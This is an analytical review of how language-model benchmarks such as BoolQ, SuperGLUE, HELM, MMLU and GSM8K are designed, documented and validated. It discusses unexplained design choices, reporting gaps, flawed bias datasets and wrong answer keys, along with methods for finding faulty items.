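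This freedom is appropriate when a benchmark compares methods, each consisting of a model and its training, but it misleads readers who attribute the score to the model alone. BERT's score on BoolQ, for instance, depended heavily on how Clark and colleagues trained it. Prompting also varies. HELM gives models five worked examples for BoolQ because some models can take in only a limited amount of text. GPT-3's developers had used 32, so anyone who compares the two results is partly comparing the number of examples. Liu and colleagues recommend that people who run such benchmarks at least report what they did.

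HELM prescribes an adaptation method, giving every model the same instructions and the same five examples for each item in a dataset. This makes the results easier to repeat, but under ECBD the designer must also ask whether the method suits every model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not. They tested T0++ with five examples although its developers had designed it to work without any. They also tested T5, an older Google model whose developers had not designed it to follow instructions or learn from examples in a prompt.

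Liang and colleagues also measured how much the prompt format can affect scores. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short scene, Meta's large model OPT reached 79.1% accuracy when each of the four possible endings was in a separate prompt without examples. Its accuracy fell to 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when all four endings appeared in one prompt after five examples. Because the layout and the number of examples both changed, the comparison does not separate their effects. It does show that a low score may reflect the format more than an inability to recognise a sensible ending. They also found that the best format differed between models, so using a single format can favour some of them.

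### Which items count

In the BoolQ paper, Liu and colleagues found only a brief mention of how the makers divided the items into training, development and test sets. Clark and colleagues do say that they put all of the roughly 3,000 questions from an earlier dataset, Natural Questions, in the training set. They give no reason, but it may have been that other researchers already had those questions, so a model could have trained on them. The effect of this choice is probably small, because the remaining questions came from almost the same process.

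Liu and colleagues incorrectly write that SuperGLUE uses the existing splits of its datasets without justifying them. Wang and colleagues warn that some of the splits differ from those in other public versions, and they explain why for the Winograd Schema Challenge. In the version used in GLUE, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the opposite answer, so a model that had memorised the training set could score far below chance. Wang and colleagues removed the overlap to prevent this.

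Wang and colleagues were less forthcoming about CommitmentBank, a task about how strongly a writer or speaker is committed to a statement. They kept only items on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the cases in which people leave their commitment unclear, so we can learn little from the score about how a model handles them. They describe the filter but do not discuss this effect.

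It is still unclear how HELM's makers chose up to 1,000 items from each dataset. Liang and colleagues do explain an earlier step for NarrativeQA, which asks about the plots of books and films. They picked one question at random for each story because testing every question would cost too much.

The missing detail determines how much a reader can infer. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a very large dataset correctly, and HELM's makers drew 1,000 items at random. The standard error is then

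√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would give a score within 2.5 points of the true figure. The gap between two models is usually more stable than this suggests, since both answer the same items. But if the makers took the first 1,000 items in a file sorted by topic, the formula would not apply, and the sample could favour models that know those topics. Nobody has to suspect HELM of this to want the sentence that would rule it out. So far it is a gap in reporting, with no evidence that the samples changed any ranking.

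### From responses to a score

All three benchmarks use familiar automatic metrics. Liu and colleagues found that the reasons given for these choices, where there were any, were mostly that a metric was standard for the task or that earlier work had used it. SuperGLUE takes its metrics for BoolQ, COPA and a test of word meanings from the original papers. Reusing metrics keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it relies on the earlier researchers having chosen well, and on their choice still making sense when the result becomes part of a score for general language understanding.

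MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, shows how much a score can depend on such a choice. Each question comes with several possible answers, any number of which may be correct. One metric, F1, rewards a model for identifying correct answers and penalises it for accepting wrong ones. The other, exact match, gives credit only if the model judges every answer to a question correctly. BERT scored 70.0 on F1 and 24.0 on exact match. SuperGLUE uses the average, 47.0, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why weighting the two metrics equally is the right way to measure reading.

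SuperGLUE's published results are detailed enough to test a different way of scoring MultiRC. One baseline always gives the most common answer, and another averages numerical representations of the words in a text, ignoring their order. The constant baseline scores 61.1 and 0.3 on MultiRC's two metrics, the second of which counts exact matches, while the word-averaging model scores 0.0 and 0.4. Overall, the constant baseline leads by 47.1 to 44.3. If MultiRC counted only exact matches, the constant baseline's overall score would drop to 43.3 with the same answers, and the word-averaging model would lead.

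The calculation shows that the averaging rule can change the order of two systems, which is a good reason to explain the rule. It does not show that SuperGLUE ranked serious competitors wrongly, since neither program is useful in practice and BERT stays far ahead of both with 66.1.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the makers of these benchmarks rarely gathered validity evidence for their choices, and that some left that work for the future. This is too sweeping for BoolQ. Clark and colleagues tested BERT on the question alone and on the passage alone. They also tried a simple classifier based on features such as the number of words shared by the question and the passage, which did no better than always answering "yes". Finally, they sorted questions by topic and found that "yes" was the most common answer in every category, so knowing the topic would not help a model guess.

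These results support the choice of items because they rule out several ways of scoring well without reading, but they do not support the choice of metric or interpreting the score as a measure of inference in general. Clark and colleagues also note that their breakdown of the kinds of inference in BoolQ may be slightly out of date, because they made it before they last updated the dataset.

### HELM's measure of demographic representation

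The most detailed criticism that Liu and colleagues make concerns HELM's word counts for social groups. Liang and colleagues use them to measure demographic representation, that is, whether a model mentions some groups too much or too little. The software divides the count for each group, over all of a model's responses to a scenario, by the total for all the groups, which gives each group a share p. It then compares these shares with reference shares q:

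bias = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

This quantity is called the total variation distance. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with four sentences that contain five male words, such as "his" and "father", and two female ones, so the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. HELM's reference is an equal split. Each share differs from 0.5 by 0.214, and half the sum of the two differences is also 0.214. Swapping the male and female words would give the same result, because the distance does not depend on which group has the larger share.

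For race, HELM has three groups: White, Hispanic and Asian. Suppose a model's summaries contain 100 of the listed surnames, of which 50 are on the White list, 30 on the Hispanic list and 20 on the Asian list. These shares differ from a uniform reference of one third by 0.167, 0.033 and 0.133. The bias is half the sum of these differences, 0.167, on a scale from 0 to 0.667. If the reference were instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, perhaps because the articles mention the groups in those proportions, the same summaries would have a bias of 0. A second model that mentions the groups equally often would have a bias of 0 under the uniform reference and 0.167 under the other.

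| Shares in the responses | Bias with equal reference shares | Bias with reference shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Model B: one third each | 0 | 0.167 |

The choice of reference alone determines which model counts as biased. Equal shares might suit someone who worries that small groups will disappear from what people read. For summaries, the proportions in the source are easier to justify, since an accurate summary of an article about someone called Martinez will normally contain that name. Liang and colleagues state plainly what equal shares imply, and their formula allows other references, but they do not defend choosing equal shares.

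This affects one of HELM's main conclusions. Liang and colleagues report that bias in the models' responses was low on average and differed little between models, though they caution that even low levels could do harm. "Low" here means close to an equal split. In their BBQ results, however, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. The two tests need not agree, because a model can mention groups equally often and still rely on stereotypes about them. But someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the models were similarly biased.

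HELM publishes its word lists, so other people can check them for faults. There is no list for Black people, and the White list includes Jackson and Williams, surnames that many Black Americans have. The Asian list includes "hong", so a summary about Hong Kong could raise the count for Asian people. The female list has "femen" where the male list has "males", apparently a slip for "females". Liang and colleagues took the lists from earlier work, so the slip may be older than HELM. Its effect is probably tiny, but nobody could have noticed it if HELM had described the lists only as standard.

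Other benchmarks can inherit a metric along with its unexplained choices. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for testing Chinese language models, adopts HELM's measure of demographic representation to assess bias. Even with word lists that suit Chinese, users need to know why a particular split between groups should count as unbiased.

### What reading the papers can establish

Liu and colleagues could establish by close reading that a paper left a choice unexplained, but not that the choice made a score misleading. The undefined causal reasoning in SuperGLUE and the unexplained sampling in HELM are gaps in reporting, and both choices may be harmless. The strongest evidence of distortion comes from HELM's own experiments on summaries and prompt formats. The calculations for MultiRC and demographic representation are intermediate evidence, because they prove that another choice could reverse a verdict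 but not that the published verdict was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also examined only three benchmarks, and BoolQ is part of both SuperGLUE and HELM, so its faults count more than once. The researchers did not look at benchmarks that are continually updated with new items. They read only papers, and they acknowledge that they may have missed or misread passages, as they seem to have done with SuperGLUE's divisions. Only a wider survey, such as Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, can show how common the gaps are.

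The case studies were not designed to test whether ECBD leads to better benchmarks. Liu and colleagues propose studies with benchmark makers and users to find out. They expect the work to take substantial resources, especially the experiments needed for support, and they worry that some makers will treat the worksheet as a checklist. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) applies the older educational framework to writing prompts for models that mark students' essays, so the scores whose validity is in question are the students'.

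## Reviews of many benchmarks: which choices go unexplained most often

Three larger reviews and a survey of practitioners indicate roughly how common gaps like those in the BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM papers are. Most benchmark makers say what ability they want to test, though often loosely. Far fewer publish what another researcher would need to repeat the test, and very few compare their scores with results from a more realistic setting. How often they give reasons for their choices is less clear, because reviewers have mostly not counted reasons separately.

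### How Bean and colleagues chose and read 445 papers

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts, rejecting papers that did not mainly introduce a new benchmark or whose benchmark needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 papers by hand and kept 445.

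The model may have rejected some relevant papers. In a trial on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and included two that did not. The experts could remove papers the model wrongly included, but they did not see the ones it rejected. The restriction to conferences may matter more, since it excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as whether it defined the ability being tested and how the benchmark's makers had selected the items. A second expert independently read 46 of the papers to check how much the answers depended on the reader. Average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was much lower on some questions, so the table gives the figure for each.

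| Design decision | What the coders found | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | The paper offers a definition | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| | The definition is contested | 47.8% of those offered | 0.317 |
| Source of the items | Reuses data from other benchmarks | 42.6% | 0.561 |
| Selection of items | Convenience sampling only | 12.3% | 0.122 |
| | Convenience sampling alongside other methods | 27.0% | 0.122 |
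| Metric | Exact match, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Comparison of models | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |
| The claim | Any evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

The figure for definitions is the shakiest. Two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it defined its ability only 54% of the time. If each had said "yes" to a random 78.2% of the papers, they would have agreed on

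0.782² + 0.218² ≈ 0.66,

or 66% of them. With fewer than 50 papers behind the comparison, the shortfall could be chance, but the coders evidently had different ideas of what a definition is. One reader might accept SuperGLUE's stated aim of testing understanding and reasoning as a definition, for example, while another might not. The 78.2% is therefore best taken as the share of papers in which one reader found something that looked like a definition.

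Some figures in Bean and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. In their results, they report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and another 27.0% used it in part, or 39.3% in total, but in their recommendations they give 27.0% as the share that used it at all. They also write in the recommendations that 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which cannot be right if 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. The 47.8% for contested definitions is first a share of the benchmarks that have a definition, and later a share of all benchmarks. The appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make contested definitions a slight majority. These errors do not affect the paper's main conclusions, but differences of a few percentage points between its figures mean little.

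The coders judged that the claims in 435 papers were consistent with the paper's own definition, and that only 18 papers overreached. Agreement on this question was high, at 0.854. NIST, by contrast, states that claims about capabilities such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measures. Both can be true because a paper may define its benchmark as a test of reasoning and then claim to have measured reasoning, which is consistent with its definition even if the items mostly test something else.

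The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is generous because arguments counted as well as experiments. A paper could qualify if its makers used real programming tasks, or if they merely suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier designs did. Bean and colleagues' appendix shows that only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The 31.2% they report for such comparisons comes mostly from the 119 benchmarks that the coders marked as realistic in themselves.

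### What a borrowed exam and a mixed ability do to a score

Convenience sampling can be a problem even when every item is sound. Suppose a problem from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, ends with multiplying 12 by 15. If the numbers were changed so that the last step was 1,247 × 3,589, the mathematical idea would be the same, but a model that is unreliable at long multiplication would now fail.

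Whether easy numbers in a math benchmark are a problem depends on what its scores are used to claim. A benchmark maker who wants to test mathematical ideas can keep the easy numbers and state that the score excludes heavy arithmetic. Someone who wants to predict how a model will handle an engineer's calculations needs awkward numbers too. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the range of possible tasks, then sampling items at random from the whole range or within each category. They add that a small set chosen this way can be more informative than a large one chosen for convenience.

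GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, raises a different issue because each item requires several abilities at once. Its makers present it as a probe of informal reasoning and attribute its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. For example, an item might say that Ana has 14 marbles and Ben has three more than twice as many, then ask how many Ben has. One model might misread the sentence and calculate 2 × (14 + 3) = 34, while another might understand it but miscalculate 2 × 14 + 3 as 29. The right answer is 31, so both models get zero, and the score doesn't show that they need different improvements.

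GSM8K's makers recognised the problem with arithmetic and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build a fix into the benchmark, for example by letting models answer with an expression such as 2 × 14 + 3 and having the scoring software evaluate it. Otherwise one laboratory may supply a calculator and another may not, and both will report a GSM8K score. Bean and colleagues also suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands, so that researchers could check which better predicts a model's mistakes.

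They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and they credit its makers with writing new items and reporting variation across several runs. They have reservations about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The scoring does not separate reasoning from reading, so this interpretation needs other evidence.

### Can anyone repeat the test?

While Bean and colleagues concentrated on what benchmarks measure, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was more concerned with whether other people can use them. It scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models, against 46 criteria drawn from the research literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two authors scored each benchmark and then settled their differences. A benchmark received 15 points for each criterion it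 fully met, 10 for each it partly met, 5 for each its makers mentioned but did not address, and 0 otherwise.

The averages were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Implementation includes working code, access to the data and precautions against models training on the test items. Benchmarks for general-purpose models averaged only 5.5 on implementation. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers provided no easy way to reproduce the results in their own paper, and for another four they provided scripts for only some of the results. The reviewers also checked websites and public code, so short papers don't explain these gaps.

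Statistical reporting was weak here too. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported the uncertainty of their results. For the other ten (42%), they did at least one of these. The corresponding figure in the larger review was 16.0%. The difference may be because Reuel and colleagues favoured well-known benchmarks and gave credit for repeated runs. Running a model five times on the same 500 items shows how much its score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with a different 500 items, so the developers of some credited benchmarks may have measured only part of the uncertainty.

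The fairly good average for design needs careful interpretation. Two of the design criteria are whether the makers define the ability they are testing and whether they explain how it relates to the task. A benchmark can earn points for both and still be a poor measure, and Reuel and colleagues left the assessment of construct validity to experts in each subject. The overall scores need the same caution, because poor code and missing statistics can lower a benchmark's score substantially even if its questions are good. MMLU got the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. Still, Anthropic reported results on both when it introduced Claude 3 without mentioning the difference in quality, and few readers would have known about it.

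### What papers on agents leave out

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two scores, about ten points apart, for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. The two teams had run the model with different surrounding software, and the benchmark's official version of that software had changed in the meantime.

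Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code. Eight were about agents, and four were about older benchmarks with fixed questions: MMLU, GSM8K and two sets of programming problems. They scored each kind of information 1 if it was fully disclosed, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 0 if not disclosed. One kind concerns the harness, the software that formats items, runs the model and scores its responses. For an agent, the harness also supplies the tools and controls when the run stops.

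| Information | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark, items used and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models on the benchmark, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem on the first attempt or after a thousand. The papers also did not fully identify the software environment the agent worked in. Some gave a label for a stored copy of the environment, but the copy's owner can later attach the same label to different contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a code calculated from the contents that changes whenever they do.

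The gap between agent benchmarks and older ones is probably smaller than the averages suggest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the harness scores pull the agent average down, but removing those scores would lower it slightly, to 0.36. The cost scores affect the gap more, and they seem to have been assigned unevenly. One of the older papers got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported the same kind of figure and got zero. With harness and cost both excluded, agent benchmarks average 0.48 on the three remaining kinds of information, and older ones average 0.71.

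This was also a small pilot study. A single auditor scored each paper once, using only the abstract and public code for two of them because the full text failed to load. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three of the scores. Their averages describe these twelve papers and cannot be used to estimate the whole field, though it would be surprising if chance alone explained why none of the papers reported cost figures. They found no false statements. Papers scored zero on an item only when they omitted the information, so a paper with a low score may still report careful work.

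### Whether practitioners agree on the tasks

A definition in a paper is not much help if its readers understand the task differently. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 people who work in NLP, most of them academic researchers, about eight common tasks. For each task they knew, respondents rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines it, how well the usual test formats capture the skill, and how good the usual datasets and metrics are.

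No task got a 6 from every respondent. Ratings were relatively high for machine translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). They were lower for sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Ratings for each of these two tasks ranged from 2 to 6, so respondents disagreed widely about whether the task has a clear, shared definition. SuperGLUE includes natural language inference, so this disagreement affects how people understand the benchmark's overall score.

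Respondents tended to think better of benchmarks for tasks they considered well defined, but this relation was weak for metrics. For example, they rated translation and summarisation as fairly well defined but had a low opinion of the metrics used for them. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that people can object to a benchmark either because they understand the task differently from the benchmark's makers or because they understand it the same way but think the makers measured it badly. A better metric could satisfy only the second group.

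The benchmark papers give some evidence that makers differ too. Subramonian and colleagues read the papers behind the benchmarks that respondents mentioned most often. According to their papers, the summarisation benchmarks XSum and CNN/Daily Mail were both meant to test language understanding. XSum was also meant to test whether models could produce new wording and cope with various subjects, while CNN/Daily Mail was meant to test whether they could use knowledge from outside the article. A model could improve at some of these abilities without improving at the others.

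The survey measured impressions. It did not ask respondents to write definitions, so two people who both gave a task a 5 may have had different tasks in mind. It also did not ask about the quality of particular benchmarks. Few ratings were below 4, which suggests that most respondents saw the definitions and benchmarks as imperfect but usable, a milder judgment than the reviews might lead one to expect.

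### The least described, justified and tested decisions

Benchmark makers most often fail to describe how they ran the test. In the largest review, nearly four in five papers gave some definition of the ability being tested, though coders disagreed about what counted as one. Only three of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench came with everything needed to reproduce the original results easily, and none of the eight agent papers gave the cost or the exact environment. These last two findings come from far fewer benchmarks, but the difference is large.

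Nobody has established which design choice benchmark developers justify least often. The coders for Bean and colleagues recorded which metric each paper used, but not whether the developers explained the choice. The 81.3% figure for exact match therefore includes benchmarks with numeric answers, where the metric is an obvious choice, as well as those with sentence answers, where it is questionable. The most likely candidate is item selection. About an eighth of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, which gives no reason to think that the items represent the ability being tested. This answer is tentative because the coders had low agreement on sampling methods.

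The least common check was whether scores agree with performance in a more realistic setting, which about 5% of papers examined. The share is slightly higher if we exclude the 119 benchmarks that coders already considered realistic, but a realistic-looking task may still fail to predict how a model performs at work. The second least common check was whether a difference between models could be due to chance, which 16.0% of papers tested.

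The reviews are least helpful for telling whether a benchmark's makers tested its validity or only argued for it. The 53.4% of papers with validity evidence could include some that only argue that their items resemble real work and others that report an experiment to check. Makers of some benchmarks in the remaining papers may have run checks but never reported them. The reviewers also did not set out to check the answer keys, so a thoroughly documented benchmark with many wrong answers could do well in all of these reviews.

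### What reporting guidance asks for

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts.

1. Define the ability, and say which aspects of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for instance by checking whether the required answer format lowers scores.
3. Select items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare results with those on the original benchmark.
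5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when models have seen the items in training, by testing for it and keeping some items private.
6. Report uncertainty when comparing models, and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, including the choice of task and metric.

They recommend that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain anything they skipped. They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every part, since some of the work is expensive. The explanations may be the most useful feature, because they would let a reader tell a deliberate compromise from an oversight, which none of the reviewers could do reliably.

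Official guidance has begun to include similar recommendations. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should state what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy, and how they will use the results. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors.

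In July, nine countries and the European Union went further in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document cites Bean and colleagues and repeats several items from their checklist almost word for word, including the request for a clear rationale for tasks and metrics. It also advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements, and warns that automation can lead them to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score. This concern is reasonable because four in five benchmarks use exact match.

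The Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and excluded the building of new ones. An evaluator who follows all of it can explain why she chose MMLU for a particular purpose, but she cannot supply reasons that MMLU's makers never gave or repeat an experiment they never described.

It is too early to know whether any of this has changed how people write benchmark papers. Bean and colleagues' sample ends in 2024, the year BetterBench appeared, and the twelve papers in the agent audit predate the 2026 guidance. To measure an effect, reviewers would have to apply the same questions to papers from before and after, preferably with better agreement about what counts as a definition.

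Moghadasi and Ghaderi are somewhat encouraged by the gradual spread of earlier reporting standards in machine learning, such as reproducibility checklists. They propose that the harness save the settings, cost and failures to a file after every run, and that maintainers of public rankings accept this file along with the score and show readers which details are missing. They prefer this to relying on authors to remember what to report or on peer reviewers to notice what is missing.

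## Inspection of individual items: what the questions contain

Someone has to read the items to find wrong answers, even in a well-documented benchmark. The reader works out each answer before looking at the key and asks whether a correct response would show the stated ability. Researchers who did this with well-known benchmarks found wrong keys and faulty grading, which mostly add noise to a score. They also found items that test something other than the construct, which a better answer key does not fix.

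### Sentences that should reveal stereotypes

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of social bias in language models. Each StereoSet item has three continuations of a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues, has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine types of bias, such as race, religion and age. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype more strongly, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model should score about 50%.

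Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined the contents of both datasets. They also examined Winogender, SuperGLUE's supplementary test of gender bias, and WinoBias, a similar test. They separated faults in the idea of a stereotype behind an item from faults in how the sentences put that idea into practice. Some of the main faults were these:

| Fault | Why the comparison fails |
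|---|---|
| The sentence states a fact | A model may prefer it because it is true |
| The sentence contains no recognisable stereotype | Neither preference shows bias |
| The two groups are not comparable, such as a nationality and a race | The sentences differ in more than the group |
| The sentences differ in several ways at once | Any of the differences may explain the preference |
| One sentence has a spelling or grammar mistake | A model may simply prefer correct English |

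Depending on the benchmark, only 0% to 58% of the tests were free of every fault on the list. The list includes small slips as well as serious faults, so these percentages do not measure how much repairing the items would change a model's score.

One CrowS-Pairs item makes a true statement about Afghanistan and a neighbouring country. If the second sentence replaces Afghanistan with a country on another continent, the statement becomes false. A model that has learned the fact will then assign a higher probability to the first sentence, and the benchmark will count this as bias. A model that has not learned it may favour either sentence, so it will tend to appear less biased on this item. Swapping the labels would not help, because the item would then reward knowledge of Afghanistan rather than the absence of prejudice.

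An item like this can get into a dataset if nobody has defined precisely what the dataset should contain. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a group of people, such as that Asians are good at maths. That definition would exclude the Afghanistan item, which is about countries and is not over-generalised. But it would admit the belief that Norwegians love skiing, and most people would want to know what harm that belief does before counting it against a model. Blodgett and colleagues concluded that the four benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they were measuring. A fuller definition would name the group, the belief and the harm, for example that an employer who thinks Afghans are dangerous may refuse to hire them. A reviewer could then quickly reject the item about the neighbouring country.

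Researchers still rely on these datasets. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as expert-validated and as a robust evaluation framework. However, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs give inconsistent results, and argues that each covers only part of gender stereotyping. To address this, it starts with a theory from social psychology that divides gender stereotypes into components, so that researchers can see which ones a dataset neglects.

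### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU's questions have definite answers, so a reader can check them against textbooks. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of its 57 subjects, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700, consulting the original source wherever they could find it. The reviewers checked for five types of error. They looked first for an unclear question or unclear options, and then for no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong answer key.

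More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, 6.49%, because the sample weighted all subjects equally, although some have many more questions than others. At that rate, about 900 of MMLU's 14,042 questions are probably faulty.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sample. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample, often on easy questions such as what a pandemic is. Logical Fallacies had errors in 26%, and College Chemistry in more than 20%. Many of the chemistry errors arose when MMLU's creators extracted questions from other documents. If a question ran over several lines, its last line could end up as option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. Gema and colleagues could not trace many other errors because MMLU's creators had not documented their procedure in enough detail.

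Some questions are faulty only because they omit context. The law questions assume American law without stating it. The answer to one question, about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties in 2013, agrees with one reputable source and conflicts with another.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rankings when they left out the faulty questions. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. The rise is smaller than it looks, because the 16th place comes from a long public list of models and the tie for first from a comparison of only ten, among which Llama had been eighth. The new ranking also uses only 43 of the 100 Virology questions, since the reviewers removed the other 57. The top score of 0.93 corresponds to 40 right answers and the next score, 0.91, to 39, so a single question separates first place from fifth.

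GPT-4's drop from 0.91 to 0.43 on Human Sexuality probably has a different cause. That subject is not on the list of those with errors in more than 10% of questions, and a model with 91 right answers out of 100 would still have at least 81 out of 90 after ten questions were removed. A difference in how the two evaluations ran or graded the model is a more likely explanation. The study firmly establishes that MMLU has many errors and that they greatly lower scores in the worst-affected subjects. It provides much weaker evidence that they change which model scores best on MMLU overall.

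### Using models' mistakes to find bad items

Expert review is slow, and most benchmarks have never had it. In the NeurIPS paper *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the responses of many models to decide which items experts should read first.

Their method starts from the practice of summarising a model by its average score, which makes sense only if the items all measure much the same ability. If they do, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too, so an item that breaks this pattern is worth inspecting. One MMLU question asks which of confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity is not a classic security property. The correct answer is correctness, but the answer key lists availability. A strong model chooses correctness and gets no credit, while a weak model that guesses has a one in four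 chance of a point, so models that do worse on the other items tend to do better on this one.

For each item, Truong and colleagues estimated the correlation between success on it and success on every other item, then averaged the results. They covered nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, using responses from between 40 and 91 models. Reviewers with relevant knowledge, including two medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai, then read the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real fault.

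They found several kinds of faults in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. In one item, a car bought for $20,000 loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year to get $7,400. Most people would take 21% off the remaining value each year, which gives 20,000 × 0.79³, or about $9,861. Another item asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The question and key are fine, but the grading software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

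The paper covers nine benchmarks, but Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, states that the researchers examined thousands and found as many as one in twenty invalid. The paper's figure of about 5% refers to questions in GSM8K, not to whole benchmarks, and comes from an earlier revision of GSM8K by other researchers. The announcement also presents the 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, when it was the highest result for any one of them.

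Even for GSM8K, the 5% figure is not settled. Truong and colleagues tested their method against labels from the same earlier revision, which mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or nearly 9%. When they checked the first 100 questions by hand and counted grading errors too, about 30 were invalid, 28 because of grading errors, one because it was ambiguous and one because its answer key was wrong. A laboratory with better grading software would not have had those grading errors. Anyone quoting a benchmark's error rate therefore needs to say what counts as an error and which software did the grading.

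### How many bad items flagging finds

A flagging method's precision is the share of flagged items that are really faulty, and its recall is the share of faulty items that it flags. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) measured both for a simple test for faulty multiple-choice questions. They replaced the wrong options with city names and flagged the questions that models still got wrong. A question about cell biology, for example, should be trivial when three of its four options are cities.

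Song and Park compared the result with the expert labels from Gema and colleagues on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which were faulty. The method flagged two questions, both faulty (100% precision, 22% recall). When they added the questions that a language model had classified as unclear, the method flagged 11 questions, four of them faulty. Recall doubled to 44%, while precision fell to 36%. With only nine faulty questions in the sample, finding one more or one fewer would change recall by 11 percentage points, and Song and Park present the figures as a rough guide.

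In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analyzed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. They used a statistical model to flag 874 items on which stronger models seemed less likely to agree with the answer key. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. The analysis included about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method caught about 710 faulty items and missed roughly 550, a recall of a little over half. GPT-5.4, rather than a human expert, judged which items were faulty in this comparison, and it may share some of the mistakes of the models under test.

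Land and Bikel also found that errors spread when benchmark makers reuse data. Mistakes in the GSM8K and MMLU-Pro answers reappeared unchanged in later benchmarks. In some cases one bad label had turned into several items.

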